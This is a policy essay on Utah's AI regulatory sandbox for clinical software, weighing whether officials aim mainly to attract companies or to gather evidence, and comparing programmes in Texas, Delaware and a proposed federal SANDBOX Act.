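Utah let Doctronic offer AI renewals without first requiring a background trial of that kind. Perhaps officials cared more about attracting companies than about collecting evidence. Nobody can observe their motives directly, but officials who mainly want to attract companies should run a programme differently from those who mainly want evidence.

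| What to check | If officials mainly want companies | If officials mainly want evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures of success | They count companies, jobs and investment | They count findings and the rules those findings changed |
| Publicity | They announce signings | They announce results, including failures |
| Entry | They approve easily | They refuse pilots that would teach them little |
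| Questions | They leave them vague | They state them before the trial |
| Evaluation | They rely on the company's figures | They pay someone independent |
| Expansion | They add pilots before earlier results are in | They wait for the results |
| Poor results | They let the trial continue | They pause or end it |

No single row is decisive. For example, even officials who care only about evidence need applicants, and may publicise signings to get them. Choices that make a programme less attractive to companies are the most informative, because officials who mainly wanted to attract companies would avoid them.

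### What Utah counts and what it announces

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't measure itself by jobs. In its 2024 report to legislators, it listed its survey, listening tour, new staff and ElizaChat agreement, but gave no figures for employment or investment. The Utah Legislature requires the annual report to cover the learning laboratory's "findings, participation, and outcomes". But in the 2024 slides the Office also claims "a strong reputation for AI policy leadership", and in an unfinished note at the end it describes itself as "a trusted partner of private industry".

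Business growth is much more prominent in the governor's wider AI programme, which the heads of the commerce and economic-development agencies jointly run. The Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative* cites more than 80,000 technology jobs in Utah and more billion-dollar start-ups per person than any other state. It also lists regulatory relief under its commitment to protect the public.

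But the sandbox's entry rules would be odd for a jobs programme. A company must have customers in Utah or plan to, but the Office's applicant guide doesn't ask it to open an office or hire anyone there. Doctronic was already connecting patients with doctors in all 50 states when Utah announced the agreement, so the state gained a service for its residents but not necessarily an employer.

The publicity better fits the view that the programmes mainly attract business. Doctronic needs approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to advertise the agreement, presumably so that the company can't imply that the state vouches for its product. Yet when the Utah Department of Commerce announced a "groundbreaking partnership" in January 2026, it quoted both of Doctronic's chief executives on the benefits, which gave the company much the same publicity as an advertisement. About three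 months into the pilot, the Office wrote that the state "does not endorse or promote any particular product".

Three of the nine items on the Utah Department of Commerce's AI news page announce new agreements, and none reports a pilot's results. The Office has published unflattering material, including Doctronic's early disagreement rates and its own criticism of the company's malpractice disclaimer, but it gives new agreements far more prominence.

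### Who gets in

Doctronic initiated contact with Utah. Adam Oskowitz, its co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and an aptitude for "technology-friendly applications". He also liked that officials were "data-driven". His comments are weak evidence for either reading, since a company is unlikely to criticise a regulator whose permission it still needs.

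Signing may also help a company with investors, as entering the British sandbox probably did for some firms. Nobody appears to have published a comparison for Utah's participants, and seven companies would be too few for a useful one. If one of them raised money soon after signing, it might have done so without signing.

Demand has grown quickly. In 2026 the State of Utah asked its medical licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. The Office has signed seven agreements so far, but it is unclear how selective it is, because many of the 40 proposals may still be under review and the Office doesn't publish how many it refuses.

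The public may never learn of a refusal. Outside reviewers must keep a proposal confidential until the company signs, and indefinitely if it never does, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's notice recruiting them. This protects applicants' business plans, but the Office could publish the number of refusals each year, with the general reasons, without naming anyone. Other states would learn something from a list of uses that Utah thought too dangerous to test.

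On paper, approval isn't easy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes an eight-step process in which the company writes a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, outside clinicians review it, and officials try to make the product fail. But the Office will generally accept a firm commitment to add a safeguard later, and its reviewers are unpaid volunteers who get about a week and don't have to put their views in writing. The Office had five employees in January, and if all 40 proposals reached the full stage, they would total between 800 and 2,000 pages.

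The eligibility rules require an applicant to show that relief would help it bring its product to market or operate more effectively. The guide does not require the pilot to answer a question the state needs answered. Officials may well consider this anyway, since they describe each agreement as a decision that a use is "worth studying". But under the written criteria, a pilot that helped a company could qualify even if it taught the state nothing new.

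### Questions and evaluators

Utah does better at stating questions in advance. The Utah Legislature requires the Office to adopt a learning agenda that names the areas it will study. Some pilots also have a clear question. Dentacor's pilot tests whether dental hygienists using its software can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The answer could lead directly to a decision about one rule.

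The Office has also given the medical board four ideas for regulating clinical AI permanently, which it calls "hypotheses":

- AI works under a doctor's supervision.
- AI earns something like a medical licence, after an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.
- Regulators rely on evidence from structured trials.
- Regulators oversee each model throughout its life, checking for bias, harm and declining performance.

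Officials who only wanted more companies would have little reason to draw up such a list. But the list is not linked to the pilots. Suppose Doctronic's software harms one patient in 2,000. Nobody has explained whether that would favour supervision, a licence or neither, so officials could interpret almost any result as support for the option they already preferred.

The Office's instructions for companies' annual reports have a similar gap. A company must summarise the pilot's overall safety and its lessons, but the two examples of lessons are the groups that benefit most and the "obstacles identified to large-scale adoption". A company that followed these examples would report which groups benefit most from its product and what is slowing its adoption, and could leave out the software's mistakes.

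Utah did not announce outside evaluators until October 2026, a year after Doctronic signed. New proposals must now also go through evaluators the Office has approved. Officials who put evidence first would have chosen an evaluator before the first patient used the service. But legislators created the Office without funding it, so the delay may reflect a lack of money more than a lack of interest. If so, the delay is better evidence of the Legislature's priorities than of the Office's.

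### More pilots before the first results

Utah's expansion is the strongest evidence that the state mainly wants to attract companies. According to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, the state liked prescription renewals as a first test case partly because the clinical risk was low. Utah approved two more companies to handle renewals before that test had produced any results from unsupervised use. It also let Nolla Health's software diagnose acne and start treatment, which the Office considers a greater clinical responsibility. Vaidya describes the state as "doubling down" despite the controversy.

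A supporter could reply that waiting for Doctronic's pilot would have been a mistake. It had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, and a regulator with one slow trial has good reason to start others. Having similar companies in the programme also lets officials compare them. The case for comparison would be more convincing if the companies had to meet the same standards, but Legion has a pass mark and Doctronic's contract doesn't set one.

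More companies could even slow the learning. Doctronic is already short of renewals, and it now has to compete with other services for some of the same Utah patients. If three companies each collect a few hundred cases, the state may have three small samples instead of one adequate sample.

There is no public record of Utah ending an agreement early. The state refused to suspend Doctronic's pilot in April, though it also made the pilot harder to advance and removed two drugs from the list. Those changes delayed the unsupervised phase the company wanted, so they are better evidence of the state's caution than its stated aims are.

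The draft law that the Office posted in November also contains a provision that companies wouldn't want. According to Nonalgorithmic, if a system acts before a clinician reviews its work and harms a patient, the patient could recover the full amount of a malpractice claim from anyone who controls the system, including its developer. Officials who only wanted to attract business would be unlikely to propose that. But the draft would also benefit existing participants, because it would allow such systems to operate only under an agreement, which would keep out competitors that hadn't signed one.

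The record partly supports both readings. Officials appear to want evidence, and have made some sacrifices to get it, but they mostly collect it from whichever products companies bring to them. The Office itself describes both aims, telling the public that the "main reason" for agreements is to gather evidence and telling applicants that the sandbox exists to "clear regulatory hurdles and provide support for companies".

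### Texas, Delaware and a federal bill

Texas's sandbox law, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* lets an approved company test an AI system for a limited time without a state licence or registration. The law firm Ogletree Deakins puts the limit at 36 months, the same as Utah's maximum, and describes the aim as fostering innovation while maintaining oversight. The firm also warns that participants face a meaningful administrative burden.

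Companies must report quarterly on matters including their systems' performance, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*. It calls such reports a "key driver" of better regulation and gives the example of a government relaxing a rule after a safe trial. A programme really meant for learning should be equally ready to tighten rules.

Texas has one safeguard that other states could copy. The state's new AI council must evaluate the risk of regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies and burdens that fall mainly on small ones. It may have little to evaluate so far, because Texas doesn't appear to have named any participants or published any findings.

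Delaware's plan is more ambitious but at a much earlier stage. AI agents would run whole businesses through a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company. Supporters told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that a sandbox would show how such businesses operate and give lawmakers data for writing rules. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give people a specific party to claim damages from. That is a reasonable goal, but an injured person could collect damages only if the company had money or insurance.

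The economic motive is unusually open in Delaware, where much of the state's importance comes from being the legal home of large companies. Spotlight Delaware links the proposal to the state's effort to keep that status after attacks by Elon Musk. Senator Stephanie Hansen, a member of the state's AI commission, said the framework would put "Delaware ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. The Fortune commentary reports that Norm Ai, an AI company, leads the partnership developing the framework for industry's involvement. This gives the company early influence on a programme that is supposed to produce evidence about its own industry.

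The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission was supposed to draft legislation by January 2026, and it was still working on a framework in December 2025 (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft from June 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. The law firm Hooper Lundy nevertheless counted Delaware among the states that had already created sandbox frameworks, so lists of AI sandboxes can exaggerate how many are operating.

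Hooper Lundy also describes the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. The act would let AI developers have federal rules waived for up to ten years while they test and release their systems. It was still a proposal when the firm wrote in early 2026, and no company appears to have received a waiver under it.

A federal programme could settle questions that Utah can't, such as whether Nolla's system may operate without FDA review. But ten years is too long for a test, because AI systems change so quickly that results from the first year might be irrelevant by the third, and a company with a decade of relief would have little need for a permanent rule. If Congress wants evidence, it could make each year's extension depend on what the company published the year before.

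### Competition between states

Zach Boyd, the Office's director, makes the standard argument for letting states set their own rules. He says in MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* that Congress will be slow and that "the states are the laboratories of democracy". For example, if Utah requires a doctor to check 250 renewals and Texas requires 1,000, both could learn whether the longer review period catches more errors.

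The opposing argument is that states will compete for companies by asking less of them. A small company with one lawyer will probably apply first to the state with the lightest terms, and officials elsewhere may drop a reporting duty to stay attractive. Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) supports sandboxes but acknowledges a risk of "a race to the bottom" with a related policy, special economic zones, where a government waives many rules in one area.

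Utah's record doesn't show such a race so far. The state tightened its terms during 2026 even though Texas had opened a sandbox and Wyoming was preparing one. This is only modestly reassuring, because a rival programme with no known participants puts little pressure on Utah. The pressure could increase if pilots attract funding. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

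The danger also depends on what the states are competing for. A factory can be in only one place, but Doctronic's permission covers patients who live in Utah, and the company could offer the same service in Texas without leaving. Utah would lose very little if it did. A company normally has only one legal home, however, so Delaware loses every business that incorporates elsewhere. The pressure to offer lenient terms should therefore be stronger in Delaware.

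Using the same software in several states could be very useful because the states could pool their results. If Utah had 600 renewals with no serious harm, it could rule out a serious harm rate above about 0.5%. Five states with 600 each could together rule out a rate above 0.1%, as long as they tested the same version, defined harm the same way and looked for it equally hard.

Publicity creates another problem. When the Doctronic pilot began, HIT Consultant (2026) predicted that states seeking healthcare technology investment would quickly copy it if it showed good results without significant safety problems. Utah wants to be a national model, so it has a reason to hope for good results, but states deciding whether to copy the pilot need to know about any bad results.

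### Whether a sandbox has to attract firms first

Supporters of Utah's approach have a serious argument that doesn't depend on jobs. Omaar (2026), in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, points out that a ban blocks good tools along with bad ones, and that regulators who have watched a tool in use can write rules for the failures that actually happen. A pilot may also expose steps in ordinary care that only cause delay. Omaar expects Utah to measure access, safety and costs to find out where the software helps, but the argument is weakened because Utah postponed most of the measurements of benefit.

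The Foundation for American Innovation adds that Utah had a political reason to let an agency grant exemptions, since established professions can lobby against each one that comes before a legislature. Doctors have a financial interest in who may prescribe, so their objections to Doctronic deserve scrutiny. But some of those objections were right, including the one about flecainide, so a process that avoids interest groups can also lose their expertise.

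The foundation accepts that deals with individual companies risk preferential treatment. It recommends that, as data comes in, states move to waivers for any company that meets a performance benchmark. That move is a good test of whether a programme is producing knowledge, since officials can't write a sensible benchmark until they know which results predict safety.

The critics' best argument is that patients are exposed to risk from the time a company gets permission until the public gets the evidence, if it ever does. Companies also negotiate directly with the Office, whereas the Utah Medical Licensing Board found out about Doctronic's agreement only after it was made. Even well-meaning officials will hear more from companies about burdensome reporting than from patients about missing safety data, since most patients don't know that it is missing.

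Supporters can reply that officials learn nothing from a sandbox without companies, so they have to attract some. The empty financial sandboxes in Wyoming and Kentucky show that a lack of participants is a real problem. If Utah had no applicants, it might be right to offer easier terms or promote the programme more.

Utah has about 40 proposals waiting, though, so it could lose some applicants without running short of companies. It is short of reviewers, patients and published results. The Office could accept only pilots that address a question on its learning agenda, and make the quarterly public reports a contractual duty instead of an expectation. Some companies would withdraw, but outsiders would have learned very little from the ones that refused to publish their errors.
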